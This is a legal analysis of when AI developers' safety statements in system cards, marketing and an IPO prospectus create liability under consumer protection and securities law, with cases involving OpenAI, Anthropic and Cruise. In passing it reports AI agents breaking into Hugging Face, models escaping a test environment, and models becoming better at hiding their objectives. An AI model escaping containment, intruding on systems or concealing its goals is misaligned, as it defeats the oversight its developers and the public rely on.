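The FTC can police deceptive claims only in commercial speech, as it acknowledged in a policy statement on advertisements that look like news or other content (FTC, 2016). To decide whether speech is commercial, it uses factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, including whether the text refers to a specific product, discusses the product's attributes (such as its health effects) and serves an economic motive. The company had published an essay-like advertisement disputing the evidence that smoking causes heart disease. An administrative judge dismissed the case on free-speech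 grounds, but the FTC revived it.

A system card has several features of commercial speech. It names a product, describes its capabilities, and usually appears the day the product goes on sale. The launch announcement often links to it, and a business customer may study it before signing a contract. California's supreme court also took a broad view of commercial speech in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), which concerned Nike's public defence of conditions in its factories.

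On the other hand, a system card does not offer anything for sale, and the developer does not pay anyone to publish it. Most of it is technical, and much of it is unflattering to the developer. SB 53 requires some of the content, so a developer can argue that it published the card to comply with the law rather than to attract customers. The First Amendment also strongly protects scientific argument, even when it is wrong.

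The developer probably has the better argument about the body of the card, but a much weaker one if its marketing staff copy a verdict from the card onto a product page. A cautious company could keep its verdicts out of its marketing, and the public would lose little as long as the verdicts stayed in the safety report.

### Would a catastrophic-risk verdict affect a purchase?

Even if a system card is commercial speech, a false safety verdict in it is deceptive only if it is material to consumers. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material, drawing on cases such as one against Firestone, the tyre maker. A bad tyre endangers the person who buys it. But if an AI model helps a stranger make a pathogen, its subscribers are in no more danger than anyone else, and they could not have protected themselves by choosing a different chatbot. Some customers might prefer a model with weaker safeguards,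 because it would refuse fewer of their requests.

The FTC partly answers this by taking consumers' preferences as given, whether or not they are objectively justified. If enough customers would avoid a company they thought was endangering the public, a false statement about that danger is material. A survey could show whether such customers exist, as could evidence that people pay more for a model with a better safety record. The presumption of materiality would help the FTC start a case, but a developer with a good survey might rebut it.

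Whether a safety claim is material also depends on the type of risk. A business that lets an AI agent into its own files and networks has good reason to care whether the agent might sabotage its work or break into other systems. Anthropic's verdict that the risk of sabotage by its models was "very low but not negligible" is therefore more likely to affect a purchase than a verdict about biological weapons. Claims that a chatbot is safe for its own users, such as teenagers, are material in the ordinary sense of being likely to affect a consumer's choice.

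### California's unfair competition law

State law can reach further than section 5. California's unfair competition law forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. Customers, the attorney general and some local prosecutors can sue under it.

The fraudulent branch resembles the federal test. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, whatever the company intended. The unfair branch is less predictable because California courts have used several tests in consumer cases. Some courts weigh the practice's harm against its benefits, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy the legislature has declared. SB 53 could supply such a policy.

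Under the unlawful branch, a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of another law, often even if that law gives private people no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers rely on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under it. This raises the question of whether a customer could base a claim on a violation of SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, although only the attorney general can collect the act's penalties.

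There is a good argument that a customer could sue under California's unfair competition law over a violation of SB 53. A private plaintiff under that law can win only an injunction and the return of money, not civil penalties, so the suit would not take over the attorney general's role. SB 53 also provides that its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies. California's consumer privacy act, by contrast, expressly bars people from using it as the basis for a private suit under another law, and the legislature could have included the same bar in SB 53 if it had wanted one.

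A developer would reply that the legislature gave a technical subject to a single enforcer, and that private suits would undo that choice. California courts do not let plaintiffs use the unfair competition law to get around an actual bar on private suits, and they have found such a bar in part of the state's insurance code. SB 53 reserves its penalties for that enforcer but doesn't mention other remedies, so the case for basing an unfair competition claim on a violation of it seems stronger. Such claims might also fill a gap in SB 53, which binds smaller frontier developers but has no penalty for them.

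A plaintiff who borrows SB 53 has to contend with its exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. The fraudulent branch has no such exemption. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court distinguished between permitting conduct and merely not forbidding it. SB 53 only excludes these statements from its own ban, which weakens any argument that its exemption also protects a developer under the fraudulent branch.

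The bigger obstacle for customers is standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and if the practice is a false statement, the plaintiff must have relied on it. A subscriber could argue that they would not have paid for the model without the safety verdict, but few subscribers read system cards. People who use a free version have usually lost no money. A watchdog group may find standing easier to establish. In a 2023 case between the California Medical Association and the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can count staff time diverted to respond to a practice as lost money or property, as long as it was not only preparing to sue.

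Public prosecutors face no such hurdle, and they can seek up to $2,500 per violation. A court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so penalties for 400 of them could reach SB 53's $1 million. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over misleading information about pelvic mesh implants. Some of that information was in technical instructions for doctors, so writing for experts does not exempt a company from this law.

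### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office contains ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and, against OpenAI alone, fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida's test for deception matches the federal one almost word for word. The complaint opens with a screenshot of the phrase "Built with safety in mind", according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), and then quotes other statements by OpenAI and Altman.

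| Statement | Where it appeared | Could it be proved false? |
|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | OpenAI's page on parental controls | Partly, with evidence about how OpenAI designed the product |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | LinkedIn post | Yes, with evidence about teenage users and the default settings |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI's page on its approach to safety | Hardly; a court might call it puffery |
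| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman's promotion of the model | Only if customers took it seriously |
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | OpenAI blog post | Yes, by checking the test results |

These statements are about whether ChatGPT is safe and useful for its users, not about catastrophic risk. The statement about teenagers, which the fraudulent misrepresentation claim relies on, is the most open to legal challenge because it is specific and concerns users' own safety.

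Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, which is closer to the kind of claim a safety report makes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of evaluation when it needed months, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. It does not tie this charge to a particular quotation, which may make it harder to show what consumers were told. OpenAI defended its safety protocols in reply to the suit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

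Florida does cite a safety report in its complaint, but as evidence that OpenAI had known of the danger for years. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI warned that when given unsafe input, the model might produce undesirable content such as "advice on committing crimes". Knowledge matters because Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one that the company knew or should have known was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI could cite the same passage to show that it did warn the public, but under the rule on overall impression, a warning in a technical report may not correct a reassuring advertisement.

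As in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, candour adds to the company's legal exposure. OpenAI would face less legal risk if it had advertised more modestly or left out the warning. Florida has also used other frank statements against the company. In *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, Perry (2026) reports the attorney general's argument that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology.

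The courts have so far dealt mainly with where to hear the case. It reached federal court in July (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida asked to have it sent back to state court, and a federal judge agreed (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). News coverage has not reported a ruling on the request.

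The motion also cites the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A court could accept these as evidence that OpenAI struggles to control its models without accepting that they show "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is false, because a break-in by an experimental agent is weak evidence of how a chatbot treats teenagers.

### The Hugging Face investigations

Florida was one of the 15 states that had written to OpenAI about the break-in on 3 August. In the letter, the Iowa Attorney General's Office and its partners wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They objected to how OpenAI had tested its models' hacking ability, but did not identify a false statement. They asked the company to stop such tests and to preserve documents, including any about its public statements on the break-in. Those documents could later support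 a deception claim, but the letter did not start a lawsuit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and opened a formal investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The article also describes reports that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, alongside broader monitoring of whether the AI industry complies with California law.

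By 16 November the investigation had become a lawsuit. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), Bonta's central accusation is that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the break-in. The state can pursue that accusation without proving that any safety verdict was false. OpenAI's safety reports could still be evidence of what the company knew about its safeguards, much as Florida has used the GPT-4 report.

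## When does a safety claim mislead investors?

Shareholders in an AI company have good reason to care whether its chatbot could help a stranger make a pathogen, though subscribers may not. If someone used the model in an attack, the developer could face lawsuits, lost customers and an order to withdraw the product, and its share price would probably fall. Investors therefore mostly avoid the doubt about materiality that weakens a consumer's case, and they also have much more money at stake.

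### What a shareholder has to prove

The main federal rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued in 1942. A private plaintiff has to prove that:

- the defendant made a materially false or misleading statement;
- the defendant acted with scienter;
- the statement had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security;
- the plaintiff relied on it;
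- the plaintiff lost money;
- the falsehood caused the loss.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. It doesn't have to be statistically significant. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of the cold remedy Zicam had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell, and it argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court disagreed, because doctors and regulators often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, and investors may do so too. The hypothetical developer whose trial of 120 volunteers gave an interval of −7 to +17 points can't assume the result is immaterial just because the interval includes zero.

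Scienter, meaning knowledge that a claim is misleading or recklessness about it, is usually the hardest element to establish. Under a 1995 statute, investors' complaints must state facts that make scienter at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. Investors generally can't demand internal documents until a judge has let the complaint go ahead, so they depend on leaks, whistleblowers and public records.

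In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let investors establish reliance on a company's public statements by presuming that the price of a widely traded share reflects them. A shareholder who has never opened a system card can therefore sue over a safety conclusion in it, which few chatbot subscribers could do. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement had no effect on the price.

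Suppose a listed developer writes in June that its model does not meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. In December outside testers show that it does, and the shares drop from $100 to $92. Someone who bought at $100 in between could claim up to $8 a share, less any part of the drop that had another cause. But if the developer made an honest mistake after careful testing, the investor gets nothing. Mere carelessness isn't enough either, unlike under SB 53. (The SEC can also enforce the rule, and it doesn't have to prove reliance or loss.)

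### The stricter rule for a share offering

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus given to investors. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of those shares sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that SEC rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading.

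The buyer does not have to prove scienter, and in most cases does not have to prove reliance or what caused the loss. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described the issuing company's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence. It can only reduce the damages, by proving something else caused part of the fall in price.

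On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering (IPO) of 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $63 and every original buyer still held their shares, the starting figure for those damages would be 980 million × $20, or $19.6 billion. That is 19,600 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. The damages would be lower if other causes had contributed to the fall. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers also have to show that their own shares came from the registered offering, which becomes hard once other shares are trading alongside them.

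Section 11 is therefore the harshest law for an honest developer whose careful safety conclusion turns out to be wrong. If the developer stated that conclusion as a fact in its registration statement, good faith would not be a defense.

### Is a system card a statement to investors?

Developers write system cards for users, researchers and regulators, so they could argue that a safety claim in one lacks the connection with share trading that securities fraud law requires. Courts read that requirement broadly. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), the federal appeals court in New York asked only whether a company had spoken in a way that would reasonably be expected to influence investors.

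In 1998, the same court considered advertisements that were similar to system cards. The drug company Carter-Wallace had placed them in medical journals to promote a new epilepsy drug, and its shareholders alleged that the advertisements hid the drug's dangers. The court held that detailed technical advertisements could satisfy the rule because analysts might use them to judge the company's prospects. The shareholders still lost two years later because they had not shown that the company knew of the danger, or recklessly ignored it, when the advertisements ran. The SEC has also looked beyond financial documents. In 2022, it sued the mining company Vale partly over dam-safety claims in its sustainability reports.

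A conclusion about safety in a listed developer's system card would probably meet the test. Materiality may still be hard to show if the company is large and diversified. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising, so an error about one model's abilities might not change an investor's view of the whole company. The same error would matter much more to investors in a company that sells little except its models.

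SEC Rule 169 lets a company that is about to list keep releasing factual information about its products to customers, provided that it has regularly done so before and doesn't aim the information at investors. A routine system card would probably qualify, and so would not count as part of the offering. Section 11 would then cover the card's conclusions only if the company repeated them in the registration statement, though Rule 10b-5 could still apply to them.

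Rule 10b-5 also applies to private developers, because it covers private funding rounds and sales of employees' shares. The SEC used it in 2018 against the blood-testing company Theranos, which never listed. But without a public market price, private investors have to prove that they actually relied on the statement. This applies to investors in OpenAI, which does not plan to list until 2027, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*.

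| Developer | Rule 10b-5 claim over a system card | Section 11 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, such as Alphabet | Possible, and investors can presume reliance | Only if the verdict enters the registration statement for a new offering |
| About to list, such as Anthropic in early November 2026 | Possible for people who trade its private shares, with proof of reliance | Possible for buyers in the offering, if the verdict is in the registration statement |
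| Private, such as OpenAI | Possible, with proof of reliance | None |

Shareholders in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, might also lose money if an OpenAI safety verdict proved false, but they probably couldn't sue OpenAI over it. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that buyers of one company's shares cannot sue another company for misdescribing itself. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled similarly in 2024 that buyers of a shell company's shares could not sue the carmaker Lucid over its statements about itself.

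### "We believe"

The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare* (2015), which the Supreme Court decided under section 11. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. Investors argued that the statement of belief was false because the contracts were illegal.

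The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion statement is untrue if the company doesn't hold the opinion, or if the sentence also contains a false factual claim. So "we believe" gives a developer real protection in a registration statement, but under consumer law it probably makes little difference to the evidence a company needs.

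But an opinion can also mislead by omission. A reasonable investor expects a company's opinion to have some basis that fits the subject. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without consulting a lawyer, or while knowing that the government takes the opposite view. A company doesn't have to mention every fact that points the other way, because investors know that opinions involve weighing evidence.

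If the invented developer wrote "We believe that the model does not meaningfully help a novice", it could leave out one biologist's mild doubts. It probably couldn't leave out a second trial in which the model raised success by 30 points, or the fact that nobody had tested the model. The Court said a company can avoid this kind of liability by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. Such a hedge makes a safety report more informative.

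### Silence and half-truths

A developer might conclude that giving no opinion is safer, and *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) partly supports that. Macquarie's subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and a United Nations agency had decided to restrict the sulphur content of shipping fuel. Macquarie did not discuss the rule's effect on its business. When it later reported a fall in storage contracts, its shares dropped about 41%. A shareholder argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

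The Supreme Court unanimously held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak, but that a half-truth does. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert, and is purely silent if he says nothing about it.

So a listed developer that gives no view on biological risk has made no statement that investors can challenge under this part of the rule. If it publishes the small trial but leaves out the second one, it has told a half-truth, which they can challenge. Saying nothing about biological risk is riskier in a registration statement, because section 11 expressly covers omissions of facts that SEC rules require, and those rules require a company to discuss the main risks of buying its shares.

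### Risks that have already happened

Companies usually describe risks with words such as "may" and "could". Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit limit how far those words protect them.

In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet had warned in its annual report that such problems could harm its business, and it then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that shareholders could pursue their claim over those quarterly reports, because a warning that something might happen can mislead if that thing has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

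The same court went further in a 2023 case against Facebook. The company had warned that third parties might misuse its users' data, although it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business when it gave the warning. The court let the claim proceed because the warning could have led investors to think no misuse had occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the issue. Other courts are less demanding. In 2015, a Sixth Circuit panel reasoned that investors don't infer a company's current condition from a warning about future harm.

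These cases matter for AI developers because their models have already done many of the things the developers warn about. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. If the company writes in a future prospectus only that its models "may" escape their test environments, investors could use the Facebook decision against it. The statement "We cannot rule out that our model will evade our controls" would have the same problem if the model had already evaded them.

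### Forecasts lose their protection in an IPO

Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements in 1995. In a private suit, a listed company is not liable for a forecast if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It is also protected if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

Most safety verdicts, such as "Our model does not meaningfully help a novice", would not qualify for the safe harbour because they describe an existing model. A forecast such as "We expect our next model to stay below the threshold" would have a better chance, since the statute covers management's plans for future products and the assumptions behind them. In a 2017 case against the software company Quality Systems, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't bring a claim about the present under the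 safe harbour by joining it to a forecast.

The safe harbour covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so private developers don't get it, and it excludes initial public offerings. A company defending a forecast about future models in its first prospectus therefore has to rely on *Omnicare*, if it presented the forecast as an opinion, and on an older doctrine under which specific warnings beside a forecast can keep it from being misleading.

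### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes the ruling that bears most directly on the wording of safety reports, a March 2025 decision about driverless cars. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued both companies and several executives, alleging that they had misled the market about the technology and the accident. A federal court in Michigan dismissed some of the claims but let key ones go ahead.

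Cruise executives had said that the company's cars were "fully driverless" and had "Level 4" autonomy. Cruise argued that the two terms meant the same thing, but the court treated them differently. It held that reasonable investors would take "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, which was true. "Level 4" comes from a scale published by the engineering body SAE, on which a Level 4 car can drive itself within set conditions without needing a person to take over. The court could test the "Level 4" claim against that definition, so investors could sue over it.

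Cruise took on more legal risk with its more precise claim than with "fully driverless", though "fully driverless" may sound bolder to an ordinary reader. The court ruled before any trial, so it decided only that the investors had alleged enough to continue, not that Cruise had lied.

The labels in safety reports resemble "Level 4" in driving automation because they have published definitions. OpenAI, for example, defines its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. If a listed developer stated that its model was below "High", a court would probably judge the claim by the developer's own definition, even though no outside body had set it. Calling the risk "low" without defining the term would be closer to calling a vehicle "fully driverless".

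But a benchmark's usefulness depends on its detail. The SAE scale describes who does what while the car is moving, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a model removes bottlenecks to cyberattacks, which is roughly OpenAI's test for "High". OpenAI has no threshold for long-range autonomy, so its statement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability would be hard to disprove in a securities case too. A precautionary label, such as the "High" rating OpenAI gave the same model, is not misleading if the company explains it.

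The court also compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found that the gaps between them supported the allegations of both falsity and scienter. After the accident, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. Federal and state rules required the company to report what had happened, but the public learned the full story only after California suspended Cruise's permit.

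AI developers will soon have similar records. New York's RAISE Act requires confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, usually every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut requires large frontier developers to send their directors and officers quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports of catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues warn that investors could use such records to argue that a company knew its public statements were false, and they recommend plain, nontechnical language in public. But investors can't demand documents until a judge has accepted their complaint, so confidential summaries wouldn't help them before then.

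Such cases are still fairly rare. Pao and colleagues cite a Cornerstone Research count of 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, up from about seven in 2023.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's public offering was the first big test of how a company that publishes safety verdicts would describe the same risks to shareholders. The company submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Anthropic amended the statement three times before the SEC declared it effective on 18 November, and trading was due to begin on the Nasdaq the next day. The company and its selling shareholders raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

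Anthropic's rival SpaceX held the previous record, having raised about $75 billion in June. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing (28%) and 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages (at most 15%). These counts fit the incentive that section 11 creates, since investors sue when a company has understated a risk but rarely have reason to sue because it warned them too much. They are still poor evidence of candour, because a company can hide an important risk among many trivial ones.

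Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company also wrote that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already circumvented them. The Alphabet and Facebook decisions favour this wording because it presents past events as having already happened.

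The weapons warning agrees with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published eight weeks earlier, but the system card gives investors a more precise account of the limits of the danger. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

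The warnings about loss of control are vaguer. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. That sentence is true as long as somebody raised the concerns, and it gives no probability. In its September system card, the company had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). His estimate is about AI in general, whereas the rating is about Anthropic's own models.

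Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger. This criticism is fair for the sentence about concerns but less so for the risk factors as a whole, where Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

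Anthropic wrote its IPO filing for people deciding whether to buy shares. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law doesn't require it to cover those risks. A catastrophe matters in a prospectus because of its effect on the investment, so even a perfectly accurate filing could be a poor substitute for a safety report.

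### The threshold that moved

Anthropic's statements about the speed of its own research are the best example of how the two kinds of document interact. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development. The company can meet it by observing or expecting progress at twice the baseline rate (two years' worth in one year). AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and a continuing trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of the relevant risk factor, and the table sets them beside Anthropic's safety reports.

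| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report, public version | AI is speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Risk Report, private version | Central estimate just below 2, and "plausible" that the true figure exceeds it |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling attributable to AI in internal measures |
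| 26 October | Registration statement | The company may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment | The company may "imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration in the past |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

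The last two entries look contradictory because they differ in scope. The system card covers one model, while the amendment covers the company's whole research programme and where it is heading. Someone who read only the system card could still have formed the wrong impression.

The gap between the two August versions is a bigger problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which supports the public wording. But METR had access to the private report and calculated from the report's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" is true of 1.97, but most readers would imagine a wider margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought it plausible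 that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold in July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

An investor might have grounds to sue over the August wording. Under *Macquarie* it might be a half-truth, and under *Omnicare* the private doubts are the kind of fact that can make an opinion misleading. The number is probably material too. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is for its AI to improve its AI, so progress at nearly double speed is important news about the business.

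The acceleration may well be good news, however, so a buyer who didn't know about it may have got the shares cheaply. Someone who sold private shares after August, such as an employee, would be the one with a grievance, and Rule 10b-5 protects sellers as well as buyers. That seller would have to prove reliance on the report and show that Anthropic had knowingly or recklessly misled readers. The company could reply that the estimate really was below 2 and that it had withheld details to protect its research.

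Buyers in the IPO have a much weaker complaint. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect on 18 November, and Anthropic had announced eight days earlier that it had met the threshold. It disclosed little of the basis for that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. But Anthropic made clear that its determination rested on expectations and that it was still assessing the data, which is the kind of tentativeness expected under *Omnicare*.

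Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If there was none, investors got the clearest statement of an important safety determination before readers of the safety reports did. This doesn't fit the idea that liability always makes companies vaguer. Between October and November, Anthropic went from warning that it might miss an acceleration, to admitting that it had missed one, to concluding that it had met the threshold. A company worried about the Alphabet and Facebook cases would be expected to change its wording this way, but the facts were also changing, and METR published its findings partway through.

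A published definition also let outsiders check the company, which they could not have done with a promise to watch for "significant" acceleration. Four days before the second amendment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public findings with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the private report.

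As a listed company, Anthropic can now use the safe harbour for forecasts about its future models. But starting with its next Risk Report, shareholders will also be able to sue over a report they haven't read.

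## Which carries less legal risk: a verdict, a hedged statement or silence?

Pre-publication reviewers can change a safety report's wording but not the model's capabilities. How much legal risk the new wording removes depends on which law the company is worried about.

### One result, five wordings

In the invented trial, novices with the model did 5 percentage points better than those with only internet search, and the developer had decided beforehand that 20 points would count as meaningful help. It could report the result in at least five ways:

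- Flat verdict: "The model does not meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon."
- Reasoned belief: "We believe that the model does not meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, because it raised success on our planning task by 5 points and we had set the line at 20. We assume that the task resembles the real one."
- Stated probability: "We put at 5% the chance that a larger outside trial will find a gain of 20 points or more."
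- Open wording: "We cannot rule out that the model meaningfully helps a novice build a biological weapon."
- Results only: "Nine of 60 novices with the model produced a workable plan, as did six of 60 without it."

Suppose the developer was honest and careful, but a year later a larger outside trial of the same model finds a gain of 30 points. The table gives a rough ranking of the developer's legal exposure, not a prediction of what a court would do.

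| Wording | What would contradict it | SB 53 | Consumer law | Securities law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat verdict | The new trial | Low, because of the good-faith exemption | Highest of the five, because honesty is no defence | Low in a system card, high in a prospectus |
| Reasoned belief | The new trial, as to the model; records of private doubt, as to the belief | Low, and the stated reasons help to prove the exemption | Nearly as high | Low in both |
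| Stated probability | No single trial; a poor record over many forecasts, or a higher private estimate | Low | Moderate, if customers read it as reassurance | Low in both |
| Open wording | No finding about the model; proof that the company already knew the answer | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Results only | A wrong count | Very low | Low, unless the presentation implies safety | Very low |

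A flat verdict is much riskier than a hedged statement or silence in only two places, a prospectus and marketing that customers rely on. Even under consumer law, a customer might struggle to show that a verdict about biological weapons affected their decision to buy.

The ranking changes if the developer was dishonest, because a hedge that would protect it from an honest mistake does little when it is hiding something. Suppose it had already run a second trial, found a gain of 30 points and not disclosed it. The flat verdict would be a knowing falsehood, and the stated belief would be insincere. The 5% would not be the developer's real estimate. "We cannot rule out" would suggest that the question was still open, and the bare results would be a half-truth because they left out the second trial.

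Stating a belief along with the reasons for it looks like the best compromise. It gives readers a conclusion and the grounds for it, and in a prospectus it carries much less legal risk than an unqualified verdict. But each stated reason is also a factual claim that a plaintiff can check. A developer that ran a sloppy safety trial would therefore be safer with wording that leaves the conclusion open, which is a reason to be suspicious of such wording when it comes without an explanation.

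### What a hedge might save

A simple model shows how much money is at stake. All the figures in it are illustrative:

expected cost = chance that the claim proves wrong × chance of a successful legal action if it does × loss

Suppose a verdict has a 5% chance of proving wrong, and that if it does, shareholders have a 20% chance of winning or getting a settlement, at a cost to the company of $500 million. (Alphabet settled over Google+ for $350 million.) The verdict's expected cost is 5% × 20% × $500 million, or $5 million. If a hedge cuts the shareholders' chance of success from 20% to 2%, the expected cost falls to $0.5 million.

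With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, the same calculation gives $10,000 for the verdict and $1,000 for the hedge. The $9,000 difference might be less than the legal fees for discussing the wording.

The next table extends the model to other laws. For consumer law, the model uses a loss of $300 million, roughly the penalty in the Johnson & Johnson case, and assumes that a hedge helps much less, because customers may overlook it. For section 11, it uses the earlier example of a $20 fall in Anthropic's share price and assumes that a false verdict in the prospectus caused the whole fall.

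| Law | Loss | Chance of a successful action: verdict, then hedge | Cost of verdict | Cost of hedge | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 20%, 2% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Consumer law | $300 million | 20%, 15% | $3 million | $2.25 million | $0.75 million |
| Securities fraud | $500 million | 20%, 2% | $5 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Section 11 | $19.6 billion | 20%, 2% | $196 million | $19.6 million | $176.4 million |

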